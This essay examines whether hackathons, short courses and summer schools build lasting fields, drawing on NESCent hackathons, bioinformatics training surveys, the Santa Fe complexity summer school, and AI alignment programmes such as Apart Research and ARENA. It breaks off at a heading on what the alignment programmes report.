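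Students leave every few years, so a student group has to recruit constantly to survive. CodeLab depended on older members teaching newer ones how to run a hackathon, and it trained future organisers through a light-hearted competition in which students built deliberately useless applications. When the pandemic stopped in-person events, new members could neither take part nor learn to organise, and the group lost much of its know-how. Ferreira and colleagues wrote their history partly to help it start again, and by 2024 it was preparing new editions of three of its events. The history doesn't follow the 90 members after they left, so it can't show how many went on to careers they would not otherwise have had.

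Attending many hackathons has a different effect from returning to the same work. In the Devpost sample, teams whose members had more hackathon experience, or had taken part in hackathons together before, were no more likely to continue their projects. Each of those events usually began with a new idea. BARCODE and CodeLab, by contrast, grew because something carried over from one event to the next.

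### Who does the work between events

NESCent repeated its hackathons on a larger scale. *Community and code* (Stoltzfus, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2017) reviews nine of them, which involved 54 team projects over about a decade. Some prototypes helped researchers win major grants, some code went into established software, and some draft standards contributed to later work. Stoltzfus and colleagues found no objective way to assess the effects on learning and friendships, but their experience suggested that the effects were positive.

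These were favourable conditions, with a small field, expert participants and a sponsor that wanted to build a community. Yet the typical team project ended with the hackathon, according to NESCent's *Community and Code*, a website that accompanies the paper. In NESCent's *Hackathon follow-ups*, the organisers advise teams to finish something before they leave, because people are unlikely to continue the work once they return to their jobs, even if they were excited about it. But the most far-reaching results came from follow-up work, which was more likely to succeed when it served the members' existing professional goals and brought benefits quickly.

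Related work continued for years after the 2006 event. *Phyloinformatics VoCamp* (Lapp, 2009) lists a working group that ran from 2006 to 2009, a hackathon on databases in March 2009, and a proposal to the US National Science Foundation for a network to support shared data standards. The VoCamp, a meeting on shared vocabularies, drew 30 people from 28 institutions. Hilmar Lapp, Arlin Stoltzfus and Rutger Vos, who co-wrote the original report, were still involved a decade later, when they helped write the history of the series. *The 2006 NESCent Phyloinformatics Hackathon* lists support from an organising body before, during and after the event as one of the conditions for success.

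However, a host organisation does not guarantee that work will continue. H3ABioNet, a bioinformatics network in Africa, ran a hackathon on cloud computing that produced working outlines of its software. *Organizing and running bioinformatics hackathons within Africa* reports that continuing the work was difficult once people were home, despite online tools for managing it. The paper recommends defining each person's role and commitment in the publications that report the results, so that people feel accountable. Pe-Than and Nolte suggest that distance also makes continuation hard because much of what a team produces at a hackathon, such as notes on a whiteboard, is difficult to edit later and makes sense mainly to the people who were in the room.

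*H3ABioNet genomic medicine and microbiome data portals hackathon proceedings*, which covers a later H3ABioNet event, is more optimistic. It reports that connections made at a hackathon often last well beyond it, and that participants were more interested in joint projects afterwards than before. But that interest may not lead to projects, since most of the student teams that planned to continue didn't.

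These cases suggest that the three advantages work mainly by making the project part of somebody's ordinary job. Existing software usually has a maintainer. A second event gives people a deadline for making progress, and a host can pay someone to organise it. NCBI's teams had a host and a regular series of events but often no maintainer for a new tool, and H3ABioNet's participants went home to other duties.

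The evidence on what happens to hackathon projects after the event is thin, because nearly all of it comes from organisers who thought their events worth writing about. A fairer test would compare teams at the same event, checking the repositories of those that extended existing software and those that started afresh after two years. Long-running series such as Astro Hack Week in astronomy, Brainhack in neuroscience and the BioHackathon in bioinformatics would offer many such comparisons. Organisers could also assign the two kinds of project at random.

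NESCent no longer exists. Its website for the 2006 hackathon held the documentation and a draft standard for exchanging evolutionary models between programs, and Duke University kept an archived copy of the event's wiki. In March 2026 Duke removed NESCent's materials from its digital repository, and NESCent's *Phyloinformatics mediawiki* now contains only a notice of withdrawal. The code that participants added to BioPerl and BioRuby never depended on that archive, because it was part of software that other people maintained.

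## Bioinformatics: what turned short courses into a profession

BioPerl and BioRuby belong to bioinformatics, the use of computers to store, compare and interpret biological data. Most of these data are sequences, which record the order of the chemical units in a strand of DNA or a protein. Within one working lifetime, bioinformatics grew from a sideline in a few laboratories into a profession with its own institutes, journals and degrees. Tens of thousands of people have also taken short courses in it, but the dates suggest that the profession's growth did more to create the courses than the courses did to create the profession.

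### Databases, then posts, then degrees

*Early bioinformatics* (Ouzounis and Valencia, 2003) reports that biologists already had many of the basic methods by the mid-1970s. They could align two sequences, lining them up so that matching units stand opposite each other, and use the differences to draw evolutionary trees. They still lacked a central collection of sequences and software, and a way for everyone to use it.

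In *Concepts, Historical Milestones and the Central Place of Bioinformatics in Modern Biology*, Attwood, Gisel and colleagues describe how sequence data accumulated. In 1965 the American scientist Margaret Dayhoff could print all 65 available protein sequences in one book. In the late 1970s Frederick Sanger's new method made DNA much quicker to read, and by 1980 biologists were writing that organising and analysing sequences had replaced obtaining them as the slow step. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) released 568 DNA sequences in June 1982, and the American database GenBank followed with 606 that December. By the end of 2010 the EMBL collection held almost 200 million entries, having doubled about every 19 months for 28 years. Such collections also needed better programs, and in 1985 a new one cut a search of 2,677 proteins from eight hours to under two minutes.

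Paid posts in bioinformatics came after the data. Ouzounis and Valencia date the first departments devoted entirely to computational biology to the 1980s, at institutes such as EMBL. Ouzounis (2012) writes in *Rise and Demise of Bioinformatics* that most graduate programmes started later, between 1996 and 2001, when employers already could not find enough people.

| Date | Event | What the field gained |
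|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Dayhoff's first book of protein sequences | Shared data |
| 1970 | First widely known method for aligning protein sequences | A core technique |
| 1982 | EMBL's DNA database and GenBank | Public data |
| 1985 | *Computer Applications in the Biosciences*, now called *Bioinformatics* | A journal |
| Late 1980s | First departments of computational biology | Posts |
| 1988 | US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) | A permanent institute |
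| 1990 | Human Genome Project begins | Money and far more data |
| 1995 | European Bioinformatics Institute (EBI) fully open | A permanent institute |
| 1996–2001 | Most graduate programmes begin | Degrees |
| 1997 | International Society for Computational Biology | A professional society |
| 1999 | Canadian Bioinformatics.ca workshops begin | Short courses |
| 2015 | The European network ELIXIR begins a coordinated training project | Short courses |

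The best-documented courses therefore started alongside the degrees, about a decade after the first departments. There may well have been earlier ones. Ouzounis and Valencia mention none, but their history is a personal account of algorithms and databases that also leaves out degrees, so the omission is weak evidence that there were none. EMBnet, a network that EMBL helped set up in 1988 to distribute its data around Europe, later provided training too and may have run some early courses. If EMBnet's courses did come first, they still depended on existing databases.

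The early careers that these sources describe did not begin with a course. Amos Bairoch was a master's student in Switzerland whose project failed because a new mass spectrometer didn't work properly. He wrote software on the machine's computer instead, typed in more than 1,000 protein sequences by hand, and in 1986 released what became Swiss-Prot, the leading hand-checked protein database. Christos Ouzounis did his doctoral research at EMBL until 1993, spent the next three years on a fellowship from the Human Frontier Science Program, a general funder of the life sciences, and later led a group at the EBI. Two successful careers aren't a representative sample, but both men had years to learn the subject, and few others did. In 1990, a decade after EMBL started its database, the American researcher Temple Smith complained that the United States still had no long-term strategy for the subject,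 particularly for postdoctoral training that combined computer science with molecular biology.

### Who paid

Attwood and colleagues attribute the growth of bioinformatics to demand, as researchers needed to access and analyse data that were piling up at an alarming rate. Doolittle (2010), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics in Protein Evolution*, similarly writes that the discipline came of age in the late 1980s, with a strong stimulus from the American genome initiative of 1989. The long delay before then supports this explanation. *The origins of bioinformatics* (2000) traces the use of computers in molecular biology to the early 1960s, so the subject had ideas and able people for a quarter of a century before it became a profession.

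But a need does not guarantee funding. In March 1979 scientists at a meeting in New York agreed that the world needed a DNA database, and the US National Institutes of Health then took about three years to decide how to fund one. In May 1996 Swiss-Prot, a database that biologists worldwide relied on, had only enough money left for two months of salaries. The Swiss government would not support Swiss-Prot without a European grant, and its application for that grant had failed because it lacked Swiss government support.

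Something similar nearly happened to the EBI. It relied on the European Union for almost half its budget, and in 1999 the European Commission rejected its application because the member states had decided that infrastructure running costs did not qualify. The institute's joint head warned that it would have to abandon its DNA database and the draft human genome. It survived, and Ouzounis reports that its budget doubled between 1996 and 2001.

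Demand is therefore only part of the explanation. Governments and charities also chose to fund the field. The Human Genome Project, at an estimated cost of $3 billion, did the most to bring demand and funding together. Bartlett, Lewis and Williams (2016), in *Generations of interdisciplinarity in bioinformatics*, credit the project with giving the field money, a purpose and a reason for people from different disciplines to work together, and with prompting the growth of conferences, undergraduate courses and departments.

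Attwood and colleagues trace ELIXIR partly to the 1999 crisis, which exposed the lack of a European system for funding research infrastructure. ELIXIR's preparatory phase began in 2008, and it now has 23 member countries, according to *Strengthening bioinformatics education*. It has since run almost a thousand short courses. In this case, the courses came from an institution that governments needed for their databases.

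### A discipline or a service?

A field can have plenty of jobs that people outside it control. In *Inscribing a Discipline*, Lewis and Bartlett (2013) drew on 41 interviews with British researchers from 2004 to 2008 and found bioinformaticians who had trained as scientists but whose colleagues treated them as technicians. Biologists produced the data, ran the departments and sat on the funding panels. A manager at a funding council recalled reviewers of bioinformatics proposals asking why they should pay for work that was not biology. Some biologists also suspected computer scientists of only wanting a new use for a favourite technique.

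Bartlett and colleagues followed this up in 2010 and 2011 with a survey of British academics in the field. About 1,000 were invited and 326 completed it. Of these, 47.6% agreed that bioinformatics is a distinct discipline and 27.3% disagreed. The paper gives the same two percentages for the statement that bioinformatics is a service, which could be a coincidence but looks like a copying error. Either way, opinion was divided. Junior researchers were more likely to call the field a discipline. Respondents who had graduated during the genome project were less likely than older colleagues to call it a service, although that difference is significant only at the 10% level in a two-sided test.

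The answers about workplaces are more useful for judging whether the field will last. About 62% of respondents said that bioinformatics was among the best descriptions of their work, but only 21% were in a department or centre that focused on it, so a count of bioinformatics departments would miss most of the people who do the work. Bartlett and colleagues quote the sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins, who argued in 1966 that a field needs more than a new idea to keep growing, because somebody must also create a new role for people who will devote themselves to it. Bioinformatics has that role, even though many of the people who fill it work for biologists.

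The popularity of the word "bioinformatics" may also be a poor guide to the field's health. Ouzounis found that the word's relative frequency on Google Trends had fallen almost sixfold in seven years. He attributes the fall to the field's success, since computation had spread through so much of biology that bioinformatics no longer stood out.

### Learning to use a tool

Bioinformatics degrees and short courses mostly serve different people. A degree trains people to develop methods or to analyse data for a living, while a typical short course teaches biologists to run existing programs on their own data. Morgan, Palagi and colleagues (2017) explain in *The ELIXIR-EXCELERATE Train-the-Trainer pilot programme* that European life-science degrees seldom included bioinformatics as a core subject, so doctoral students and even heads of laboratories looked for a course when they needed a particular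 skill. Over 2,000 people have taken the Portuguese courses described in *Training Experimental Biologists in Bioinformatics*, and the vast majority were laboratory biologists who wanted to use the tools in their own research.

Such courses can still help the field. One doctoral student told Lewis and Bartlett that biologists kept asking him to find genes for them. He wanted to write programs they could run themselves, so he could spend his time on development. A biologist who can do a routine analysis frees a specialist for research. The biologist may also collect more data and return with harder questions, which creates more work for specialists. Ouzounis describes a "people paradox", in which bringing computers into biology increased the demand for people instead of reducing it.

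Some of Lewis and Bartlett's interviewees show the limits of this kind of training. One molecular biologist used the programs without knowing what algorithms they contained. Another felt he ought to learn R, a programming language for statistics, but had no time and thought somebody else should do it for him. A few days' teaching could make either of them a better user, but neither wanted to become a bioinformatics researcher. Counting them as new members of the field would therefore overstate its growth.

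### What the follow-up surveys found

ELIXIR has the largest set of records. *A framework to assess the quality and impact of bioinformatics training* (Gurwitz, Gaur and colleagues, 2020) sets out common questions for all of ELIXIR's courses, so that organisers in different countries could combine their results. The questions cover who attended, what participants thought of the course and, six months to two years later, whether it had affected their work. Between September 2015 and August 2019, ELIXIR ran 986 events and trained 21,841 people.

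The average event lasted 2.8 days. If attendance was similar at long and short events, the events totalled about 62,000 participant-days, roughly the working time of 90 three-year doctorates. ELIXIR chose to give many people a little training each, which makes sense for spreading the use of tools but would be a poor way to produce researchers.

Gurwitz and colleagues' long-term survey drew 328 replies from the 2,977 people who had attended 129 of the events, a response rate of 11%. Before the course, 46% of respondents had never used the tools it covered. Afterwards, 31% used them at least weekly and another 59% occasionally. About half reported none of the listed outcomes, which included publications and collaborations. Gurwitz and colleagues suggest that these outcomes take longer to appear, which is reasonable, especially as nearly a quarter of the replies came less than six months after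 the course.

They conclude that the training has had a positive impact on participants' work. The rise in tool use is believable but weak evidence for this. About 65% of respondents had come to learn or build on something for their current work, and many of them would presumably have learned the tool from a colleague or a manual if the course had been full. Like the Carpentries' survey, this one had no comparison group. Only people who had agreed to further contact could reply, and the known users number about 296 of the 2,977.

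One ELIXIR course trains people to teach bioinformatics, so it is more relevant to whether a field can replace its own teachers. About 90 people answered a follow-up survey, and 70% of them had gone on to teach or organise training. Many of those who did had probably planned to teach anyway, but the course could still have made them better at it.

Of these surveys, only the one of the Canadian workshops covered careers directly. For *Continuing Education Workshops in Bioinformatics Positively Impact Research and Careers*, Brazas and Ouellette (2016) wrote to 1,276 of the more than 2,000 people who had attended since 1999 and received 256 usable replies. Of these respondents, 122 said the workshops had contributed to at least one publication, and 174 had met new contacts. Forty-six (18%) reported an effect on their career, which could mean a change of career, a new job or a promotion.

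Those 46 are about 2% of everyone who had attended. The true share is probably higher, because some people who didn't reply must have benefited too. But 18% is probably too high for participants in general. Ninety-nine of the respondents had come to more than one workshop, and Brazas and Ouellette say they encouraged replies by appealing to people's sense of community and mentioning that the workshops' funding was vulnerable. They also point out that people who pay a registration fee may be unusually motivated, which would be a selection effect.

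Until 2006 the workshops were broad introductions that lasted one or two weeks. From 2008 they covered advanced topics in two to five days. This fits with universities taking over the basic teaching, although Brazas and Ouellette attribute the changes to advances in science and technology, new ways of learning and participants' needs.

A more recent survey adds little about lasting effects. Resendez, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the Efficacy of an Open Access Biomedical Informatics Boot Camp*, evaluated a free online programme that the University at Buffalo ran in summer 2023. Although it was called a boot camp, its 23 lectures of an hour and a half were spread over nearly seven weeks. More than 400 people signed up, and an average of 38 attended each lecture live, though recordings were available. Among the 68 people who answered a survey at the end, the share who called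 themselves beginners fell from 33.8% before the programme to 8.8% after it.

That is a fall from 23 people to six. Respondents gave both ratings after the programme had ended, and nobody tested their skills. At least 43 of the 68 were already doctoral students or clinical informatics fellows, so the programme had not recruited them to the subject. Nine respondents found the classes too hard and four too easy, a common problem when anyone can join. Resendez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how much people retained.

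### Did the courses build the field?

These surveys can't show that courses built bioinformatics, because most of the participants were not trying to join the field and the posts came first. The demand explanation fits the dates better and also accounts for the courses, since biologists with data they can't analyse will sign up for courses that offer help.

The argument for the courses is strongest for the late 1990s. If employers had more vacancies than qualified applicants, a shortage of trained people was limiting growth, and anything that trained people faster would have helped. A two-week course might have been enough for a physicist who could already program or a geneticist who had taught herself statistics. The Canadian workshops began during this shortage, and some of the 46 career effects may be such cases. The same course would have achieved much less in 1975, when there were few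 jobs for its graduates.

So the profession probably grew because of public money and a rapid increase in data, while courses spread its tools and helped some people enter it a little sooner. This judgement relies heavily on the order of events. It is also too easy to explain any field's growth by saying there must have been demand for it. A test would have to measure demand separately from growth, for example by how much each university spent on sequencing, and then record when each ran its first bioinformatics course and created its first post in the field. If demand was decisive, posts should have followed sequencing money whether or not the university had run a course. If courses mattered, universities that ran them early should have gained more posts than others with similar sequencing budgets. Even this comparison would not be conclusive, because an ambitious university might have done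 everything early.

A lottery for course places would give a clearer answer about individuals. Morgan and colleagues report that Europe had too few courses to meet demand, so organisers of oversubscribed courses could allocate places by lot. Five years later, they could check applicants' job titles and publications, counting papers that present new methods separately from those that only use existing ones.

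Africa may be a better test of what courses do for a whole field, because in some places they arrived before the degrees. Fatumo, Shome and Macintyre (2014), in *Workshops*, recommend student-run workshops for advanced subjects that universities do not yet teach. Fatumo worked in Nigeria at a branch of H3ABioNet, the African bioinformatics network, which runs courses and hackathons. African researchers can download the same public sequences as anyone else, but they have had fewer local posts to apply for. H3ABioNet exists to serve H3Africa, a genome research programme, so training and paid demand for analysis partly arrived together. Enrolment figures and satisfaction scores could not separate their effects. A record of where participants worked ten years later might, particularly if it compared countries that had H3Africa projects with countries that had only the courses. If participants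 in the countries with only courses had created posts and degrees at home, that would be good evidence that courses can start a field. If most had moved abroad or returned to other work, that would suggest that training achieves little without funding for jobs.

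## Complexity science: a famous summer school and a field without departments

Bioinformatics had departments and institutes before most of its short courses, whereas complexity science has had a famous summer school almost from the start. Yet few universities have created posts in complexity science. Its researchers study systems such as ant colonies, cities, epidemics and financial markets, whose many parts interact to produce patterns that nobody could deduce from the parts alone. Their best-known centre is the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), a small private institute in New Mexico that opened in 1984 and held its first Complex Systems Summer School in 1988.

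### A month in Santa Fe

SFI's founders were senior physicists from Los Alamos National Laboratory and several American universities. The sociologist Li Vigni writes in *Complexity sciences* (2021) that they agreed computers could bring disciplines together, but agreed on little else. Some wanted to study artificial intelligence, a few cognition, and others the life sciences. They settled on complex systems only after several discussions, and defined the term loosely enough to include almost any discipline.

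The summer school is just as broad. *A breeding pool of ideas* (Brown, Murray and colleagues, 2021) uses records of 823 people who attended between 2005 and 2019, excluding 2011, when the records were poor. That is about 59 people a year. Life scientists, social scientists and physical scientists came in nearly equal numbers. About three-quarters of participants were master's or doctoral students, and most of the others were postdoctoral researchers or professors. Applicants in 2019 needed two letters of recommendation, and SFI describes the competition for places as strong.

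The school has lasted four weeks for most of its history, but in 2026 it ran from 9 June to 1 July. The Santa Fe Institute's *Complex Systems Summer School* page lists a fee of $4,500 for academics and $6,000 for people from companies, including room and meals. Participants attend lectures on subjects such as networks, simulation and nonlinear dynamics (the mathematics of systems in which a small change can have large effects). They spend much of the remaining time on group projects.

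Participants devise these projects themselves. Some bring data from their own research, while others choose a topic far from their usual work. In 2019 they wrote ideas on a whiteboard in the first week and signed up for the ones they liked. SFI sets no rules about who works with whom. Teams most often have four members, and most people join more than one. In *CSSS 2009 Santa Fe-Final Papers*, one team modelled marriage markets with too few women or men, another studied how animals forage while migrating, and a pair used bioinformatics tools to build a family tree of languages from their words for the numbers one to ten.

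The Santa Fe Institute now asks for final reports at the beginning of November, four months after participants go home, and gives certificates only to those who submit one. Like the conference deadline that helped the BARCODE team, this requirement gives people a reason to return to the work.

### Who works with whom

People at an interdisciplinary school may still team up with others like themselves. To test this, Brown and colleagues drew a network for each year, with a line between any two participants who shared a project. They then measured how concentrated each person's collaborators were in particular groups, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

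HHI = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Each p is the share of a person's collaborators who belong to one group, such as one discipline. Someone who worked with two biologists, a physicist and an economist has a score of 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Someone who worked only with physicists has a score of 1, whatever their own discipline.

To see what scores chance would produce, the researchers kept the lines of each network in place and shuffled the participants among the positions 500 times. The real teams looked much like the shuffled ones in gender, career position, country and university prestige, but not in discipline. The average score for discipline was more than one standard deviation above the shuffled average in seven of the years, and more than two above in three of those seven. Random teams would probably have exceeded one standard deviation in about two years and two standard deviations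 in none.

This clustering was modest. Mathematicians and statisticians worked with each other 1.56 times as often as expected by chance, although there were only four or five of them in a typical year. The figure was 1.22 for engineers and 1.21 for computer scientists. Social scientists worked together slightly less often than expected.

This is an encouraging result for SFI, whose first president, George Cowan, thought the traditional disciplines had become so isolated that they were strangling themselves. But people who apply to such a school presumably want to work across disciplines already, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The data come from wiki pages that participants filled in during the school, so they may show who signed up for a project rather than who stayed with it. The pages are also incomplete. They yielded 67 usable records for 2018, when SFI counted 80 participants.

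Four participants in the 2009 school examined the same question more closely by mapping their cohort's contacts at three points during the month. They found that people mixed well, but connections could form and break quickly. Whether people studied similar fields seemed to influence which connections might last. If this cohort was typical, the networks in Brown and colleagues' study may overstate how much lasting contact the school creates between disciplines.

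Ideas also seem to move mostly from mathematical fields into social science. Social scientists and physical scientists each made up 17% of participants, but 35% of projects were on social or behavioural topics and only 3% were on physical science. Brown and colleagues suggest that people with mathematical training were applying their methods to social questions, as in a 2009 project that modelled rebellion as a contagion.

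Brown and colleagues did not study what became of the 322 projects. They suggest that later research use publication records to assess the programme's overall impact.

### A meeting point for other disciplines

SFI's founders wanted to establish a new discipline, and Li Vigni argues that they failed. He bases this on archives, visits to about a dozen institutes and 198 interviews with 170 people, of whom 115 were complexity scientists.

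His test is whether a field can reproduce itself as a profession. It needs degrees and doctorates to train newcomers, and its own societies, journals and departments. It also needs support from governments, industry or the public, and employers who create posts for people with its skills. The criteria for a durable field are similar, except that it does not have to call itself a discipline.

Complexity science does badly by this test. Li Vigni names only three doctoral programmes, in Britain, the United States and Portugal, and thinks only the Portuguese one covers most of the theories and tools of the Santa Fe Institute (SFI). His list omits one at Indiana University, but SFI itself has called opportunities for doctoral training in complexity "sparse". SFI cannot run a doctoral programme of its own because it does not award degrees, according to ShareNM's *Santa Fe Institute* entry. Some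 of its members launched a journal, *Complexity*, but it struggled because complexity scientists preferred to publish in more prestigious journals in their own specialties. Most of the institutes Li Vigni visited rely on visitors and have few resident researchers.

Until the mid-1990s SFI pursued its founders' goal of a general theory of complex adaptive systems, meaning systems such as economies and immune systems that change in response to their surroundings. In 1995 the journalist John Horgan published an article that called the field "flaky" and SFI "fact-free". The institute officially gave up the general theory and turned to narrower ones about subjects such as the growth of cities and the metabolism of animals.

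Only six of the 115 complexity scientists still supported the idea of a separate discipline. This is strong evidence because Li Vigni found most of his interviewees through SFI and its counterpart in Paris, where one would expect the most support for the idea. A French geographer reported feeling no more like a complexity scientist than a geographer. A German biophysicist recalled colleagues leaving "complexity" out of a project's title because they thought the word was "too oversold".

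Li Vigni also reports that young researchers may struggle to find a permanent job after spending time at a complexity institute. Someone who uses physics to study society, for instance, has to persuade a physics department that the work contains enough physics. This is plausible, but a record of where former members found jobs would be better evidence than interviews. Bioinformaticians also often work in other fields' departments, but those departments hire them as bioinformaticians.

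He therefore calls complexity science a "scientific platform", a place where specialists from several disciplines meet, share tools and look for money together before going back to their own departments. Many hold minority views there and need allies. They use the complexity label when it helps. Between 2004 and 2015 the European Commission spent over €100 million on complex systems research, and an official there told Li Vigni that some applicants falsely claimed to have ideas from the field.

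In *Living in Complexity*, Feliciangeli (2026) interviewed and observed researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, which dates from 2015, and found a similar mixture of attachment and unease. The researchers struggled to feel that they belonged or had a secure place in complexity science, but they valued the hub as an alternative to traditional disciplines and to academia in general.

### Influence without departments

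A defender of complexity science could accept almost all of this and still call the field a success, arguing that its aim was to change how other disciplines work and that new departments were never essential. Li Vigni himself provides much of the evidence for this reply.

His clearest example is computational epidemiology, which a few physicists founded in the 2000s using methods from network theory and statistical physics. Public health specialists were at first reluctant to treat the physicists as colleagues, but accepted some of them as the physicists' forecasts succeeded and the two groups got to know each other. Lauren Ancel Meyers, who attended the summer school in 1998, has had a career of this kind. She joined the biology faculty of the University of Texas at Austin in 2003 and has worked with health officials on forecasting respiratory diseases.

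Complexity scientists have influenced other fields too. Some network specialists now hold dominant positions in physics and computer science. Quantitative geographers, active since the 1960s, adopted the new methods in the 1980s to model how cities grow. People have used SWARM, a simulation program developed at SFI, in biology and military planning. Brown and colleagues mention the rapid growth of computational social science, which uses computer models and large datasets to study human behaviour. SFI has taught a graduate workshop in that subject for about as long as most researchers in the field have been working. Santa Fe Institute's *Summer rearview* (2019) records the workshop's 25th anniversary.

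SFI's share of the credit for this influence is harder to judge. Li Vigni notes that the field's main methods came from elsewhere and predate SFI, except for one kind of simulation in which many simple agents interact. SFI adapted the methods, spread them and brought their users together. He adds in *Computing complex systems* (2025) that the institutes SFI inspired use more or less the same methods, which suggests that SFI set a standard.

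The number of institutes is a less reliable measure. Li Vigni counts about ten in 1994, twenty in 2001, forty in 2005 and more than sixty in 2010, after which growth stopped and some closed. These figures come from an approximate list on a physicist's blog, which includes centres older than SFI, centres that adopted the label for convenience, and physics laboratories whose members often ignore SFI and sometimes despise it. Li Vigni thinks the boom after 2000 very likely came from the success of network theory. If so, complexity science grew, as quantum computing did after 1994, because researchers had found a technique that worked.

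"Influence" is also a vague standard, since almost any idea that survives somewhere can meet it. A stricter standard would be whether the people who use the ideas can train successors. Computational epidemiologists in ordinary university departments can, because those departments award doctorates and hire staff. A computer scientist in Paris told Li Vigni that complexity science was somewhere to "have fun" outside the work that leads to promotion, and researchers who treat it that way do less to sustain the field.

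But being a platform is not necessarily a sign of decline. Li Vigni also classes cognitive science and his own field, the social study of science and technology, as platforms. A few universities have also built what he found lacking. The Vermont Complex Systems Center's *Publications* page advertises a master's degree and a doctorate in complex systems and data science.

### Two doctorates at once

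Indiana University has tried a more demanding solution. In 2017, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation, it began admitting students to earn two doctorates, one in complex networks and systems and the other in a subject such as cognitive science or sociology. Each student has a supervisor in each field. The second doctorate should help with the career problem Li Vigni describes, because a graduate who applies to a sociology department will have a doctorate in sociology.

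Ginda, Börner and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing the next generation of Complex Networks and Systems scientists*, report that 35 students had joined by 2021. By 2024, seven had graduated with both doctorates and nine had left. That leaves 19, most of whom were still enrolled. (The paper puts the number at 20 in one place and 15 in another, and 20 can't be right if the other figures are.)

Only seven of the 35 students had graduated, but 14 had started as recently as 2020 or 2021. Of the nine who left, four took a master's degree in informatics, four were still enrolled in other graduate degrees at Indiana, and one earned a doctorate elsewhere. Still, the programme has been slow and small. It admitted about seven students a year, and the summer school taught more people in a single month than Indiana admitted in five years.

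Students had mixed views of the training. One said their research would have been impossible without a structure that let them work in two departments. Another complained of "a lack of training in the actual methods and tools of complex systems", which is what the summer school teaches. Students' satisfaction with the programme's community also fell between 2019 and 2023, though the pandemic disrupted meetings and the response rate fell with each survey, from 78% to 25%.

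Eighteen of the 35 students had published work linked to the grant. Publication records were more reliable than the participants' own reports. The programme asked students to report their publications every year, but the evaluators found 27 of the final 90, almost a third, only by searching databases for the grant's number.

The evaluation can't yet show whether earning two doctorates leads to a better career, because Ginda and colleagues leave assessment of the programme's longer-term goals to future work. It also can't show that complexity science now sustains itself at Indiana. The programme depended on a five-year grant with a one-year extension, and it admitted its last students in 2021.

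### Projects, partnerships, careers and the field

SFI itself says that summer school projects often lead to manuscripts and longer-term collaborations. *Complex Systems Summer School 2012-CSSS Success Stories*, an SFI page that encourages supervisors to send their students, adds that most alumni are still in academia, many have tenure, and nearly two dozen have become postdoctoral fellows at SFI.

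Some projects certainly continued. Only one of the 25 papers on the 2009 list has a note that a conference had accepted the work, which was Massimo Mastrangeli's solo project on tiny devices that assemble themselves in a fluid. Another team finished with a research proposal and invited readers to carry it out. The lack of notes on the other papers means little, because nobody had to keep the page up to date. The teams' names are public, so a researcher could search for joint papers by all 322 teams and compare them with joint papers by people who attended in the same year but never shared a project. Until somebody does, "often" could mean half the projects or a tenth of them.

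There is also a little evidence of lasting partnerships. Marcio Pie, a biologist who attended in 2001, wrote that he was still working with another alumnus and expected to get two or three papers out of it. The Santa Fe Institute held its first alumni reunion in 2018, and more than 60 people came, out of about 4,000 who had attended its in-person programmes. That turnout does not suggest a close-knit community, though the trip to New Mexico may have kept some alumni away.

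The careers are impressive but hard to credit to the school. Most participants were already graduate students or academics, and SFI had chosen them from a competitive pool, so many would have stayed in research anyway. St. John's College's *How a Classic Liberal Arts Education Set Aviral Chawla (SF22) Up for Success in a Cutting-Edge STEM Field* reports that Chawla had already decided to take a doctorate at the University of Vermont when he attended the summer school in 2024. The school more plausibly changes what researchers work on. Pie, for example, wrote that ideas from his month in Santa Fe had led to several of his later projects.

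SFI itself could offer few posts, and the postdoctoral fellowships were temporary. If the early schools were about as large as those of 2005 to 2010, roughly 1,250 people had attended by the end of 2011, and the nearly two dozen who became postdoctoral fellows were about 2% of them.

Even so, SFI has recruited some of its later teaching staff from the school's alumni. John Miller attended the first school in 1988, joined SFI's external faculty the next year and later co-ran its workshop in computational social science. Paul Hooper, another alumnus, was its director of education in 2018. In the early 2000s SFI also ran the summer school in Eastern Europe, Asia and South America. Li Vigni writes that these schools led indirectly to new complexity institutes in the host countries, but he mentions this only in a note and does not name the institutes. Evidence that their founders met at the schools,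 or decided there to start an institute, would make the case much stronger.

The summer school has therefore probably helped careers and the field most, though not in the ways its founders intended. It has taught many researchers new methods, though they might all have become researchers anyway. It has also helped to sustain a meeting place for nearly forty years, but has not produced many posts. Complexity science still has more newcomers than it can employ under its own name, and it survives largely because physics, biology and social science departments pay their salaries.

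## Hackathons, camps and introductory courses in AI alignment

Unlike complexity science, AI alignment has its own employers, including AI companies, charities and a British government institute. Its short programmes are largely meant to supply these employers with researchers. A newcomer may take an introductory course, spend a weekend at a hackathon and join a part-time project before applying for a full-time fellowship such as MATS.

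Apart Research runs weekend hackathons, which it calls research sprints. Teams have 48 hours to test an idea and write a report. Those who want to continue expand the report into a blog post, and the most promising teams enter the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning it into a research proposal. Some then join a part-time fellowship of four to six months and write a paper.

AI Safety Camp runs online for three months. People with some research experience propose projects and choose their own teams from the applicants. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which people take intensively in one week or spread over several weeks. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering full time in London for five weeks, the first of which is optional. SPAR pairs beginners with mentors for part-time remote projects that last about three months.

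| Programme | Length | People taught | Selection | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research, sprints | 48 hours | Over 5,000 at 45 events by November 2025 | Little before the event | About $42 a person |
| Apart Research, Studio | 4–6 weeks | 45 since December 2024 | Sprint report and blog post | About $1,000 a person |
| Apart Research, fellowship | 4–6 months | 105 | Work in the Studio | About $5,000 a person |
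| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | 159 at the ninth camp | Project leads choose | $126,000 for the twelfth camp's basic costs |
| BlueDot Impact | 25–40 hours | Over 10,000 since 2022 | Application | – |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 26 in summer 2026 | Coding test and interviews for 571 applicants | $12,000–18,000 a place (estimate) |

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1 million for ARENA, whose fifth, sixth and seventh courses taught 84 people. Each place cost about $12,000 if the grant paid for all three courses, or about $18,000 if it paid for only the last two.

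### What the programmes report

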